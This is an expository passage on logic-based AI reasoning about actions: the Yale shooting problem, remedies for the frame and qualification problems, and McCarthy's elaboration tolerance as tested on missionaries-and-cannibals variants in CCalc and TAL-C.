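The notation ab(f, e, s) means that event e in situation s makes fact f stop being true. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person, taking the world from S0 through S1 and S2 to S3. No axiom makes any fact abnormal with respect to waiting, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. The model with this outcome has one abnormality, ab(alive, shoot, S2).

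In a second minimal model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait, and the person survives the shot. The only abnormality in this model is ab(loaded, wait, S1). Every model has at least one abnormality, because if the gun stays loaded through the wait, the shot kills the person, which is an abnormality for "alive". The program can prove that the person is alive up to S2, but not whether the person is alive at S3. This became known as the Yale shooting problem, and most later work cites the longer account in *Nonmonotonic Logic and Temporal Projection* (1987).

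Hanks and McDermott explained the second model by the order in which we make assumptions. If we start at S0 and assume at each step that things are normal, the gun stays loaded and the shot turns out to be the exception. If we start at S3 and work backwards, we first assume that the shot is normal with respect to "alive". Then the gun wasn't loaded in S2, so it must have stopped being loaded during the wait.

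Researchers already knew that two defaults could conflict. In the Tweety example, the rule about canaries conflicts with the rule about things in general. The shooting example has only one default, but its instances conflict with each other. Hanks and McDermott got the same result in Reiter's default logic, which gives two extensions, and in the nonmonotonic logic McDermott had helped develop. Replacing the situation calculus with a different logic of time didn't help either.

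In both the glue and the gun examples, an earlier exception that nothing causes prevents a later one that has an obvious cause. Minimisation compares only sets of exceptions, so it does not prefer either outcome. The exception is a fact that changes in the gun example and an obstacle to an action in the glue example, so a planner that had some other way to keep facts unchanged would still have the glue problem if it minimised obstacles in this way. As Thielscher observes, the two examples defeat two proposals from the same article by McCarthy, which used abnormality for both the frame problem and the qualification problem.

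Hanks and McDermott concluded that the logics they had examined were "inherently incapable of representing this kind of default reasoning". They knew that a more elaborate form of circumscription could pick out the right model, but they thought it would contribute little, because someone would first have to work out on other grounds which models to prefer, and the new axiom would only encode that preference.

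In the 1986 notes, McCarthy was surprised that Hanks and McDermott drew so general a conclusion from so little evidence. He also denied that having several minimal models is a defect in itself. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally aren't, a program *should* stay undecided about whether Nixon was a pacifist. The same circumscription can still imply that he was conservative if Republicans normally are. McCarthy accepted that this didn't answer the shooting problem, for which he suggested changing the axioms, "e.g. by reifying causes" (treating causes as objects in the theory). Lifschitz took a similar approach in 1987, adding axioms that describe the causal connections between actions and changes. Simple forms of circumscription could then handle the shooting problem and a world of blocks that a robot can move and paint.

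McCarthy was right that logic could handle the example. But Hanks and McDermott had a point about what produces the correct answer, since each successful repair gave the program information about time or causation that minimisation alone doesn't use.

### Preferring later exceptions

The most direct repair is to prefer models in which abnormality occurs as late as possible. Hanks and McDermott noted that the expected model has this property, and they credited Yoav Shoham with the term for such models, "chronologically minimal". The gun's spontaneous unloading happens in S1 and the death in S2, so the preferred model is the one with the death. The repair also works for the glue, where the three unwanted abnormalities are all in S0 and the expected one is in S1.

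Hanks had written a program that got the shooting example right by working from past to future to compute what persists. Kautz's *The Logic of Persistence* (1986) showed that logic could express the same order. Under its definition, one model is better than another if, at the earliest moment when their exceptions differ, its exceptions are a proper subset of the other's. The paper then gave a version of the circumscription formula for this ordering and used it to prove that the victim dies.

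At the end of the same paper, Kautz gave an example in which the method fails. Kautz leaves a car in the parking lot in the morning and later learns that it is gone. The method puts exceptions as late as possible, which implies that the car stayed in the lot until just before Kautz found out. But a thief could have taken it five minutes after Kautz parked. Preferring later exceptions often works because causes come before effects, so a program that postpones exceptions tends to rule out uncaused ones first. This justification doesn't apply when the program has to infer earlier events from a later situation. Kautz concluded that the problem needed "a richer theory of causation".

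The "murder mystery" in *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (Baker and Ginsberg, 1989) is a variant of the shooting example in which the mistake goes beyond bad timing. The program is told that Fred is dead after someone fires at him and then waits, but not whether the gun was loaded at the start. Anyone would infer that it was. But a loaded gun kills Fred at the first step, whereas if the gun is unloaded, he survives the shot and dies during the wait without a cause. Chronological minimisation selects the second story because its exception comes later, and so implies that the gun was *not* loaded.

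McCarthy eventually adopted a method of this kind. *Actions and Other Events in Situation Calculus* (McCarthy 2002) minimises abnormality in one situation at a time, holding fixed whatever earlier events have already brought about. In the glue example, the program would first conclude that nothing is wrong in S0, and when it reached S1 it would have to conclude that A is stuck. It could no longer avoid an abnormality in one situation by introducing one in another. McCarthy recommended the method only for projection, where all information about the future comes from reasoning forward, so the premises can't include a fact about a later situation, such as the car's absence. McCarthy also disliked relying on whoever sets up the problem to know that forward projection is appropriate, and would have preferred this to follow from the formalised facts.

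The restriction is serious for the qualification problem. An agent that assumes its actions will work must be able to learn when one fails, and "the robot failed to move A in the fifth situation" is a premise about a later situation.

### Letting actions cause abnormalities

Thielscher's repair uses causes directly. *Causality and the Qualification Problem* (Thielscher, 1996) presents an early version using McCarthy's example, in which someone puts a potato in a car's tailpipe and then tries to start the engine. If the program minimises obstacles over the whole story, then in one minimal model the potato is too heavy to lift, so it never gets into the tailpipe and the engine starts.

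Thielscher made "action a is disqualified" a fluent, disq(a). The program assumes that this fluent and others that describe abnormal circumstances, such as a clogged tailpipe, are false *in the initial situation only*. Afterwards they keep their values unless an action changes them, directly or indirectly. The indirect changes come from causal rules:

```
potato-in-pipe   causes  clogged
clogged          causes  disq(start)
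heavy            causes  disq(put-potato)
```

To choose between models, the program compares only the abnormal fluents that are true at the start. The expected model has none. The model with the immovable potato has two, heavy and disq(put-potato), so the program rejects it and works forward from the expected model. Putting the potato in the pipe clogs the pipe, which disqualifies starting the engine.

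The 2001 version adds a label to each abnormality that gives its cause, so ab(movable(A), glued) means that A is immovable because of the glue. It also adds a label for exogenous causes, which lie outside the agent's own actions and can make an abnormality appear or disappear at any time. The program uses Reiter's default rules to assume that nothing is abnormal in S0 and that no exogenous cause changes this later. Thielscher describes this as assuming away "unjustified causes for abnormalities rather than abnormalities themselves."

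Here is the glue example again:

```
S0     by default          nothing is abnormal
       therefore           the robot can move A, and it can glue A
glue   direct effect       glued(A)
       causal rule         glued(A) causes ab(movable(A), glued)
S1     therefore           the robot can't move A onto B
```

In the original version, every model had to contain an exception that counted against it, so the program could swap one exception for another. Now the abnormality in S1 is an effect of gluing, and no default rules it out, so all the defaults can hold at once. A model in which A is already immovable in S0 would violate a default unnecessarily, so the program excludes it. Thielscher proved that the theory has exactly one extension, which contains all three expected predictions.

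Because abnormalities now persist, the robot can glue A down, move other blocks, and still know afterwards that it can't move A. If the glue comes off, the abnormality labelled "glued" ends too, but any other reason why A is immovable remains. The theory also correctly predicts that when two actions disable each other, whichever the robot performs first succeeds and blocks the other.

The causal approach also gives more cautious predictions when an action's result is uncertain. In an example that Erik Sandewall suggested to Thielscher, a driver parks in a neighbourhood with a "tail pipe marauder", who may or may not put a potato in the exhaust while the car stands there. Shoham's version of chronological minimisation assumes that any obstacle the program can't prove is absent, so it predicts that the engine will start. Thielscher's theory treats both outcomes of the wait as possible and makes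 no prediction. Similarly, if the robot leaves its glue exposed to the air, the glue may or may not dry out, so the robot can count on being able to use it now but not after exposing it.

Thielscher's theory also accepts premises about later situations. If a move unexpectedly fails after a series of other moves, the program can infer that something went wrong at some point along the way, with no preference for the last possible moment. (What else an agent can learn from a failed action is a large subject of its own.)

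This requires more machinery than McCarthy had hoped for. The theory needs solutions to the frame problem and the ramification problem before it can address the qualification problem, because the robot has to work out what gluing changes, what follows indirectly and what stays the same. Thielscher built on the fluent calculus, a formalism that already had both solutions, and reported that a programming language based on it had successfully controlled robots. The 1996 paper describes a remaining computational difficulty. Before the program can assume that the engine will start, it must check that the assumption is consistent with the rest of its knowledge. In a standard reasoning system, this means considering and excluding every potential obstacle in the theory. Thielscher suggested that a solution would need a different, probably parallel, architecture that ignores each constraint until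 some information activates it.

The proof of the three predictions also depends on somebody having written the rule that glue makes a block immovable. Without that rule, glue is an unlisted condition for moving A, and the theory handles it no better than circumscription or default logic does. The robot glues A to the table and predicts that it can now put A on B. Exogenous causes let the theory represent an obstacle that nobody listed, but the program's default is that there are none, and nothing overrides that default until the robot tries to lift the block and fails.

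## Elaboration tolerance and the missionaries and cannibals test

Thielscher's robot will predict that it can lift a glued block until somebody writes the rule that glue holds blocks down. Nobody can write every such rule in advance, so the work needed to add one later matters. *Elaboration Tolerance* (McCarthy, 2003; first version 1998) calls a formalism elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify a set of facts expressed in it when circumstances change or new phenomena turn up. Each such change, for example "there is an oar on each bank", is an *elaboration*.

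English is very tolerant of elaboration, at least among people with the same background knowledge. If someone who knows the river puzzle hears that there is an oar on each bank, they understand the new puzzle without needing the old text rewritten. McCarthy wanted logical theories to work the same way. He called an elaboration *additive* if it consists only of added sentences. The person adding them doesn't need to know how the existing sentences are worded.

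According to McCarthy, tolerance of added preconditions is one criterion for a good solution to the qualification problem. The STRIPS version of rowing does badly by this criterion, because someone has to edit the action's definition to make rowlocks a requirement. The "prevents" axioms of 1980 do well, because an axiom about glue can be added without changing the others. Elaborations can also add people, places or actions, or change a number, and a formalism that handles one kind of change may fail on another.

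Elaboration tolerance makes a missing fact easier to add once somebody knows it, but it doesn't help an agent notice that the fact is missing. It makes a theory easier to repair when a condition is unlisted or inexpressible. When a condition is unchecked, the agent needs to make an observation instead.

McCarthy held that elaboration tolerance requires nonmonotonic reasoning. Unless told otherwise, the solver has to assume that the boat works, that there is no bridge or second boat, that nobody can ford the river and that crossing doesn't require a visa. It also has to assume that the party is as small as the text allows. Otherwise, it might take "one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ" to mean that there is a fourth missionary.

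### Early versions of the idea

McCarthy was already dissatisfied with the usual treatment of the puzzle in *Representation of the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (1972), where he wrote that the compact mathematical version "is not the problem but the solution", because the hard part is getting to it from the facts about rivers and boats. In *Notes on the Missionaries and Cannibals* (1978), he asked for a program that could also defend its solution against attack and solve modified versions of the puzzle.

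The 2003 paper dates the first mention of elaboration tolerance to 1988, but McCarthy was already using the term in private notes by June 1983. His example was moving a block, which the situation calculus and STRIPS both treat as a single step. In conversation we can add that the person dropped the block or that some sugar spilled during the move. Neither formalism could represent an event that happens during an action. He also compared ordinary programming to educating a person by brain surgery, because a programmer has to read a program's internals to change its behaviour, whereas we can usually just tell a person something.

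McCarthy (1988), in *Notes on Elaboration Tolerance and Reifying Contexts*, explained why the usual advice on building models doesn't suit artificial intelligence. In statistics and logic textbooks, the modeller first decides which phenomena to include, then chooses a sample space or a set of predicates. A general database of common-sense facts can't be built this way, because an unexpected event may make almost anything relevant. McCarthy's example was a program that plans air travel from published schedules and prices. An experienced travel agent who reads that a summit meeting is about to start in Moscow might route a passenger through a different city, but the program has no way to represent that news.

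The 1988 draft proposed a remedy based on *contexts*. The database stores holds(p, c), meaning that p holds in context c, instead of storing the fact p alone. The context carries the usual assumptions, such as that "penguin" refers to a bird and not to a brand of cigarettes. Further operations would produce new contexts that change some of those assumptions. The draft left the details open, and fifteen years later McCarthy still listed contexts among the things that should help.

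### What the three digits leave out

McCarthy needed a fixed example to test formalisms on, much as geneticists use fruit flies, and he chose the river puzzle. The representation he wanted to get away from comes from Amarel, in *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, who reformulated the puzzle five times to make it easier for a computer to solve. Amarel started with named people who board the boat, cross and get out again. One of the later versions is the three-digit one, with m missionaries, c cannibals and b boats on the first bank. In McCarthy's formal version, the whole puzzle comes down to this:

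```
start and goal    (3, 3, 1) and (0, 0, 0)
safe              m = 0 or m ≥ c on the first bank,
                  and the same for 3 − m and 3 − c on the other
move (i, j)       i missionaries and j cannibals cross; i + j is 1 or 2
result            (m − (2b − 1)i,  c − (2b − 1)j,  1 − b)
```

The factor 2b − 1 is 1 when the boat leaves the first bank and −1 when it comes back, so the same formula subtracts people on the way out and adds them on the way back. One solution takes eleven crossings:

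331 → 310 → 321 → 300 → 311 → 110 → 221 → 020 → 031 → 010 → 021 → 000

There are only 32 possible triples, compared with 128 states if each person has a name, and as the 1978 notes put it, "any search will do". Amarel got these savings by finding facts about the puzzle that let the search ignore something. The trouble is that an elaboration can make those facts false:

| True of the original puzzle | What the search can leave out | A variant in which it is false |
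|---|---|---|
| It doesn't matter which missionary or which cannibal crosses | Names | Only one missionary and one cannibal can row |
| There are always three of each | A separate count for the far bank | Three missionaries can convert a cannibal |
| Any solution also works if run backwards | Half the depth of the search | There is an oar on each bank |

(The last row holds because, with an oar on each bank, only one person can make the first crossing, while two can make the last.)

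Adding a bridge disrupts the formulation least. The triples can still describe where everyone is, and the party can walk across in pairs of one missionary and one cannibal, going from 331 through 221 and 111 to 001. But every move in the formula changes b to 1 − b, so it can't produce these steps, which leave b at 1. The goal 000 is also wrong, since it requires the boat to have crossed too.

When there is one oar on each bank, the state also needs to include where the oars are. A cannibal can row over alone with one oar, pick up the other and row back. The state is then 331, as it was at the start, but two people can now cross together, which they couldn't before. Amarel's search abandons any line that returns to an earlier state, so it would reject the trip for the oar, although no solution is possible without it.

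The arithmetic fails if missionaries can convert cannibals. After the first crossing in the solution above, three missionaries are alone with one cannibal. If they convert him, there are four missionaries on the first bank, which the triples don't allow, and the expression 3 − m gives minus one missionary on the other bank. Whoever wrote this expression had already done part of the solver's work by relying on what McCarthy called "a law of conservation of missionaries".

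Amarel observed that a language with sufficiently basic elements can always express the rules of a problem, but that its state spaces are "astronomical". He proposed translating the English text into a detailed language that accepts many different problems, then letting the problem solver find a more compact representation for itself. McCarthy's 1972 note similarly suggested proving that the triples correspond to a fuller description, so that a quick search through the triples would settle the original question. *Abstraction as a Form of Elaboration Tolerance* later used an interactive theorem prover, ABSFOL, to relate two well-known representations of the puzzle by abstraction. In this approach, elaborations go into the detailed description, and the solver then has to work out the compact one again because the facts that justified the old one may no longer hold.

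### Kinds of change

McCarthy's own axioms keep the people as individuals and let any set of them try to cross. In simplified notation, the main ones are:

```
¬Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s)) → after group crosses from b1 to b2,
      Inhabitants(b1) = the previous inhabitants without group
      Inhabitants(b2) = the previous inhabitants together with group

Crossable(group, b1, b2, s) → 0 < Card(group) < 3
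```

Card(group) is the number of people in the group. A linking axiom implies that a crossable group crosses normally unless some further aspect is abnormal. Unlike the list of triples, these axioms don't fix the set of possible situations in advance, so they leave room for things nobody has mentioned.

The simplest elaborations add sentences. To express "only one missionary and one cannibal can row", McCarthy added one sentence that makes a crossing abnormal if nobody in the group is a rower, and another stating that exactly one missionary and exactly one cannibal are rowers. The variant "the missionaries can't row" reuses the first sentence and adds one stating that no missionary is a rower. This variant has no solution, because any solution would have to put two missionaries in the boat at some point.

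*Changing a parameter* is harder in ordinary logic than in English. In English we can just add that there are four missionaries and four cannibals, but in ordinary logic that sentence contradicts the statement that there are three of each. McCarthy thought that a logic with a suitable method of revising beliefs should make the correction, but for the time being someone had to replace "certain occurrences of the number 3" by hand. The 3 in the capacity rule has to stay, because it is unrelated to the number of missionaries and replacing it would increase the boat's capacity.

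Some changes affect the theory's language. *Adding an argument* turns a predicate such as cannibal(x) into cannibal(x, s), so that a person can be a cannibal in one situation and not in another. Every existing sentence that uses the predicate then needs the extra argument. *Splitting an entity* replaces one thing with two, so that each can have its own properties. For example, a theory may have to distinguish strong cannibals from weak ones.

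*Going into detail* means describing what happens inside an action. Crossing the river may involve rowing, fetching oars or bailing, but these parts aren't fixed like a program's subroutines, so the fact that somebody crossed doesn't imply that anyone rowed. In one of McCarthy's variants, the boat may be damaged at any time and have to go back for repairs. A theory that treats a crossing as one indivisible step must then split it in two, which is the same difficulty as in the spilled sugar example of 1983.

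### An oar, a conversion and a walk on water

To express the variant with the oars, McCarthy added a precondition in the form of an abnormality. In simplified notation:

```
Card(group) > OarsInBoat(s) → Ab(Aspect1(group, b1, b2, s))
```

If there are more people in the group than oars in the boat, the crossing is abnormal and the main axiom no longer predicts that it will work. The theory also needs an action for putting an oar in the boat and facts about where the oars start. These changes only add to the theory, and the precondition applies without any change to the main axiom. The new puzzle takes thirteen crossings, two to fetch the oar and then the usual eleven.

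However, McCarthy found the formula "a bit ad hoc" because it requires as many oars as people. If a later elaboration gave the boat room for three, the formula would require three oars for three people. The English sentence covered only one or two people, and McCarthy's translation generalises it wrongly. A successful elaboration may therefore still make the next one harder.

Letting missionaries convert cannibals requires a change to the vocabulary. If "missionary" and "cannibal" are fixed properties, adding sentences cannot make the same person a cannibal before conversion and a missionary after it. These properties have to depend on the situation, and the theory needs a rule that three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him. McCarthy warned against logical languages with separate *sorts* (built-in types of object) for missionaries and cannibals, because they "freeze the intolerance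 into the language itself".

The obvious precaution is to let every property depend on the situation from the beginning. McCarthy was tempted by this but suspected it would lead to an infinite regress, though he couldn't say exactly how. If the missionaries convert the cannibal left with them after the first crossing, the journey shortens to nine trips, the minimum for any six people in a boat for two.

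In the third variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, and the solver should know that he can walk on water. One way to get the right answer is to change the capacity rule so that it doesn't count him:

```
Crossable(group, b1, b2, s) → 0 < Card(group \ {Jesus}) < 3
```

The backslash removes Jesus from the group before the count, so he can accompany two other people. McCarthy called this "education by brain surgery". The change works only if someone finds the right formula, understands its form and alters the right part.

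He then offered an additive alternative:

```
Crossable(group, b1, b2, s) → Crossable(group ∪ {Jesus}, b1, b2, s)
```

This means that any group that can cross can also cross with Jesus. McCarthy thought that it "seems to be a cheat", since it doesn't mention walking on water. A more serious fault is that the added sentence, as printed, allows fewer crossings, when McCarthy wanted to allow more. If two ordinary missionaries can cross, the new sentence implies that they can also cross with Jesus, which makes three people, but the original capacity rule allows at most two. The two sentences together therefore imply that no two people can cross unless Jesus is one of them.

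The fault arises because the capacity rule states a *necessary* condition for crossing. Added sentences can make such a rule stricter but can't relax it. For the variant in which the biggest cannibal fits in the boat only if he is alone, one adds that any crossable group containing him has no other members. One could instead write that any group of one or two people *is* crossable, and use circumscription to assume that no other groups are. The sentence about Jesus would then work, but the one about the biggest cannibal would contradict the rule. A rule that accepts both changes needs its own exception clause, and its author has to expect changes in both directions. McCarthy's general principle was that the elaborations a theory tolerates depend on which aspects of the subject it treats nonmonotonically.

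A correct sentence about capacity isn't enough for the harder version of this variant, in which four missionaries and four cannibals have to cross. McCarthy's solution first gets three cannibals to the far bank, with the boat back on the first bank. Two ordinary missionaries then row over while Jesus walks beside them. All three must arrive together, because the three cannibals there would outnumber one or two missionaries. A theory that permits only one action at a time could describe Jesus's walk and the boat's crossing separately, but not at the same time, as this solution requires. *LLM+AL* (Ishay and Lee, 2025), which used sixteen of McCarthy's variants to test language models, reports that the walk reduces the number of crossings from eleven to seven with the original six people.

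### Five pairs in a boat for three

McCarthy chose these variants partly because people handle them easily. He wrote that people will agree on what the modified problem is, and on whether a proposed solution is acceptable. They are less reliable about whether a solution *exists*. For a boat that holds three, he originally stated that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross but that five of each could not. In September 2003 he added a note that this was wrong, because Joohyung Lee had shown that five of each can cross:

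```
551 → 520    three cannibals cross
    → 531    one cannibal returns
    → 510    two cannibals cross
    → 521    one cannibal returns
    → 220    three missionaries cross
    → 331    one missionary and one cannibal return
    → 030    three missionaries cross
    → 041    one cannibal returns
    → 010    three cannibals cross
    → 021    one cannibal returns
    → 000    two cannibals cross
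```

Amarel's paper, which McCarthy cited, already contained an eleven-crossing solution that differs from this one only near the beginning. It also explained the limit. If there are missionaries on both banks, they may not be outnumbered on either. Since the totals are equal, each bank must have as many missionaries as cannibals. To get from N missionaries on the first bank to none, the party has to pass through these balanced states.

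A boat for k people can take at most k missionaries on the trip that first reaches a balanced state. One missionary and one cannibal then bring the boat back, to keep both banks balanced. This leaves N − k + 1 missionaries on the first bank, who must all fit in the boat together. So k must be at least (N + 1)/2, and a boat for three can move at most five pairs. Extra trips between balanced states don't help, because a boat for three can take only one of each over, and one of each has to bring it back. A boat for four can take two of each over, so it can move any number of pairs. Ishay and Lee (the same Joohyung Lee) give the corrected limit as five pairs.

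People tend to miss the step from 220 to 331. The corresponding move in the original puzzle, which Amarel remarked on, is a stumbling block because it looks like a step backwards. McCarthy's mistake shows that someone can understand an elaboration without knowing its consequences. Even if a formalism allows "the boat can carry three" to be added as a single sentence, the solver could still face a difficult search.

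### The same conclusions, different reactions

The logician Tom Costello suggested an example to McCarthy that shows how much depends on wording. Suppose that two authors write down the puzzle as follows:

```
Theory A:   3 missionaries, 3 cannibals, boat capacity = 2
Theory B:   3 missionaries, 3 cannibals, boat capacity = missionaries − 1
```

Theories A and B have the same consequences, including that the boat holds two people. If we change the numbers to four missionaries and four cannibals, the boat still holds two in theory A, and the puzzle has no solution. In theory B, the boat now holds three, and all eight people can cross.

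So elaboration tolerance is a property of how the facts are written, not of what the theory implies. McCarthy concluded that if a program translating English into logic keeps only the logical consequences of the text, it may lose the information that determines how later changes should work. Theory B has the same consequences whether its writer meant that the boat's capacity depends on the size of the party or just wanted an indirect way to say "two".

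Costello's example depends on *replacing* a sentence. If theories A and B are equivalent and someone adds the same sentence to both, the results are equivalent too. This is also true under circumscription, because equivalent theories have the same minimal models. The same elaboration can therefore have different effects on equivalent theories only if it isn't additive, meaning that it does more than add sentences. This is a further reason to prefer additive elaborations, since their effect doesn't depend on how the existing sentences are phrased.

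### What McCarthy's axioms couldn't accept

McCarthy wanted a formalism as elaboration tolerant as English with its background knowledge, but said his paper didn't achieve this. To avoid the Yale shooting problem, he preferred interpretations in which exceptions occur later, and he ruled out premises about the future. Ruling out such premises excludes elaborations about later events, such as a report that the boat turned up on the wrong bank.

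Other variants test how efficiently a solver reasons. In one, everybody has a different hat and may exchange it with somebody else. This should make no difference to the crossing, but there are 720 ways to distribute six hats among six people, and a naive search would treat each as a new state. A solver can't be built to always ignore hats, though, because they could matter in a further elaboration. McCarthy imagined one in which the largest cannibal won't eat the smallest missionary if that missionary is wearing the largest missionary's hat. He wanted to be able to tell a solver to look first for a plan without hat exchanges, and to have it find that plan as easily as if nobody had mentioned hats.

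Another variant has two parties too far apart on the river to affect each other. Solving both puzzles should take roughly the sum of the work for each. A planner that considers every way of interleaving the two sets of crossings does far more work, even though neither puzzle's facts change the solution to the other.

The list also includes a leaking boat that someone must bail while someone else rows, an island that lets any number cross, and a cannibal who may steal the boat, which introduces probability. By 2003 the list had twenty entries. McCarthy admitted that he didn't know how to write a theory in the situation calculus that tolerates all of them, "or even most". He offered the list as a challenge to anyone who claimed that a logical formalism was elaboration tolerant. Lifschitz (2000) took up the challenge in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*.

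## Formal languages designed to accept added facts

Lifschitz answered McCarthy's challenge with a running system, the Causal Calculator (CCalc), which answers questions about actions described in a formal language. According to Texas Action Group's *The Causal Calculator*, the program began as part of Norman McCain's 1997 dissertation at the University of Texas. Lifschitz used it to encode ten variants of the river puzzle. Lee (2005), in *Automated Reasoning about Actions*, describes that work and gives a newer encoding in an extended version of the language. (This is the Joohyung Lee who corrected McCarthy about the five pairs.)

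### Every fact needs a cause

CCalc's language rests on rules of this form:

```
F ⇐ G      F is caused if G holds
```

The program accepts an interpretation only if everything true in it has a cause. The test collects the left side of every rule whose right side is true in the interpretation. The interpretation is a model if it is the only one that makes all the collected formulas true.

A default is a rule with the same formula on both sides, such as ¬ab ⇐ ¬ab, where ab means that something is abnormal. If ab is false, the rule applies and the program collects ¬ab. Only this interpretation satisfies ¬ab, so it is a model. If ab is true, the rule doesn't apply and the program collects nothing. Both interpretations satisfy an empty collection, so the one in which ab is true is not a model. The program's only model is therefore the one in which nothing is abnormal.

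We can now add the rule ab ⇐ true. If ab is true, the program collects ab and accepts the interpretation. If ab is false, it collects both ab and ¬ab, which contradict each other, so it rejects the interpretation. The program now concludes that something is abnormal, even though the first rule is unchanged.

This also avoids the problem of the glued block, which circumscription allowed to be immovable from the start for no reason. Here, an abnormality that no rule produces has no cause, so no model contains such an abnormality.

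To find a plan, CCalc combines the rules for each fact into one "if and only if" statement and passes these statements to a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for truth values that make a set of formulas true. The values it finds describe a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. When somebody adds a rule, CCalc recomputes the statements.

### From an English sentence to two added lines

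These are the main laws of the basic puzzle in Lee's encoding, slightly simplified. V is a vessel, L a place, G a group (mi for missionaries, ca for cannibals) and N a number.

```
cross(V) causes loc(V)=L if to(V)=L unless ab1
cross(V) increments num(G,L) by N if to(V)=L & howmany(V,G)=N unless ab3
cross(V) decrements num(G,L) by N if loc(V)=L & howmany(V,G)=N unless ab4
constraint ¬outnumbered(num(mi,L), num(ca,L)) unless ab6
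nonexecutable cross(V)
      if howmany(V,mi) + howmany(V,ca) > capacity(V) unless ab8
constraint capacity(boat)=2 unless ab10
```

The first three laws describe how the boat and its passengers move. The others keep the missionaries from being outnumbered, forbid overloading the boat and set its capacity. Each "unless" makes its law apply only when the labelled exception is false, and the exception is false by default.

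The destination, to(V), and the number of passengers, howmany(V,G), are *attributes* of the crossing. The language keeps them separate from the action's name, so a later file can add an attribute without giving "cross" another argument. Lee does this in the basic puzzle, where one file describes a boat going somewhere and a second adds its passengers.

To express "the boat can carry three", Lee includes the basic file and adds two lines:

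```
caused ab10
constraint capacity(boat)=3 unless ab14
```

The first line disables the old capacity and the second sets the new one. With five pairs, CCalc found a plan of eleven crossings. It also verified that no plan of any length works for six pairs, but Lee had to supply the key condition that at least four missionaries are on the first bank whenever the boat is there, and at most three are on the second bank whenever the boat is there.

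The variant changes no existing line, but whoever writes it has to know that ab10 labels the boat's capacity. Switching off ab8 by mistake would remove the ban on overloading and let any number of people into the boat. McCarthy wanted people to be able to add facts without knowing how the existing sentences are worded, which this encoding doesn't allow. The encoding also works only because Lee attached an exception to nearly every law in advance.

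### Ten variants, and one that wasn't on the list

Lee reports that Lifschitz "factored out" what the ten variants had in common and never modified this common part. Each variant adds a few lines to it. The lack of modification is less impressive than it sounds, because Lifschitz chose the common part to fit all ten variants. The labelled exceptions came later, so he had to leave out anything that a variant would contradict.

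Lifschitz encoded ten of McCarthy's first nineteen variants, according to a comparison of running times in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation* (Gustafsson and Kvarnström, 2004). These were the boat for three, the oars, the restriction to one rower of each kind, the two variants about the biggest cannibal, conversion, the bridge, the leak, the island and the fast rower. He left out the boat described only as a rowboat, the hats, four of each, missionaries who can't row, walking on water, theft, damage to the boat, food for the cannibals and the two distant parties.

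Some of these elaborations would have been awkward to add. The encoding counted people without naming them, so it couldn't assign a hat to a particular person. It also couldn't handle two simultaneous actions that change the number of people in the same place, so Jesus couldn't walk beside the boat as it crossed.

This limitation also made some plans longer. Lifschitz's solution for the conversion variant takes ten steps because nobody can convert a cannibal while others are crossing. Lee's version defines how much each action adds or subtracts, and the program sums the contributions, so the conversion can happen during the first crossing and the plan takes nine steps. The bridge variant takes four steps instead of five because people can use the bridge and the boat at once.

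Lee also tried his own variant, which adds a second boat that holds one person. It exposed two assumptions in the basic laws. Suppose one cannibal is on the left bank. The laws don't explicitly forbid two cannibals from leaving it. With one boat this doesn't matter, because their departure would leave −1 cannibals on the bank, which the program rejects. But if another cannibal arrives in the second boat at the same time, the total is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the program accepts the crossing even though only one cannibal was there to leave.

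The other assumption concerns safety during a crossing. If two missionaries and two cannibals are on a bank and one missionary leaves just as another arrives, the numbers are equal before and after, but in between one missionary is alone with two cannibals. Lee handled both cases in an extra file that counts who is departing and who is staying, again without editing the basic file. The language could express these unlisted conditions, in this report's terms, once somebody noticed them, but declaring a second boat and nothing else would have produced wrong plans without warning.

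A short elaboration can make a puzzle much slower to solve. In the published timings for Lifschitz's encoding, the original puzzle took 17.6 seconds. Requiring the biggest cannibal to travel alone raised this to 9,746 seconds, or more than two and a half hours.

### Replacing a rule by naming it

Gustafsson and Kvarnström wrote the puzzle in TAL-C, a logic with an explicit timeline, and organized it like an object-oriented program. In such a program, a *class* is a type of thing whose members share attributes and rules called methods. A subclass inherits these but can *override* a method with its own version. In the TAL-C version, each method applies on the condition that no subclass overrides it, and a new version of the method makes that condition false for members of the subclass.

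They knew McCarthy's variants but tried to ignore them. For instance, they deliberately wrote the boat's limit of two into its class as a fixed number. The variant with room for three then needs a new class:

```
class SIZEBOAT extends BOAT
attribute SIZEBOAT.capacity
boat_limit:  people on board ≤ capacity      overrides boat_limit in BOAT
```

The override works much like Lee's "caused ab10", but the author refers to the old rule by a meaningful name, and the replacement applies only to boats of the new kind. Gustafsson and Kvarnström covered all nineteen variants without removing or changing any part of their description of the domain. That description excludes the *problem instance*, which lists the people and banks and where everyone starts, and they wrote a new instance for each variant. The variant with four missionaries and four cannibals therefore still replaces 3 by 4, the change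 McCarthy had complained about, but they don't count it as an edit because it is in the problem instance.

They also had to adapt the rules that choose moves. One rule, meant to keep the program from repeating itself, rejects any step in which no group changes size. The trip to fetch an oar includes such a step, so they overrode the rule for that variant.

Their method has more trouble with combinations of elaborations. Boats with oars, boats with an adjustable capacity and boats that can be damaged are three separate subclasses of BOAT. Each class extends only one parent, so a damaged rowboat for three needs a further class that combines their rules. McCarthy wanted a theory to accept one elaboration after another, but these elaborations were mostly added separately to the original puzzle.

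A change that only adds rules can still have the wrong meaning. With Jesus among the original six people, Gustafsson and Kvarnström report a five-step plan, but Lee's program determined that at least seven steps are necessary. The plans probably differ because the overriding rule lets Jesus move between any two places, connected or not. The inside of the boat counts as a place, so he can step from it straight onto the opposite bank and could then send the empty boat back across the river. Ishay and Lee had to correct a different mistake by hand when a language model wrote rules for this variant.

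Unchecked conditions can also make a plan unreliable. Gustafsson and Kvarnström find a plan by finding a model in which everyone reaches the far bank, and they note that this is safe only if the theory leaves nothing open except which actions to take. If it also leaves open whether the oars are in the boat, the program can select a model in which they are, and return a plan that works only if they are there. CCalc's solver can do the same if the starting state is not fully specified.

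### Separate parts and levels of detail

Eyal Amir's object-oriented first-order logic divides a theory into smaller theories. As Gustafsson and Kvarnström describe it, these form a graph and exchange information through "interface vocabularies", the terms that neighbouring theories share. Someone can rewrite the theory of boats without reading the theory of appetites, as long as the shared terms keep their meaning. The structure may also speed up proofs, since a theorem prover can work on one smaller theory at a time.

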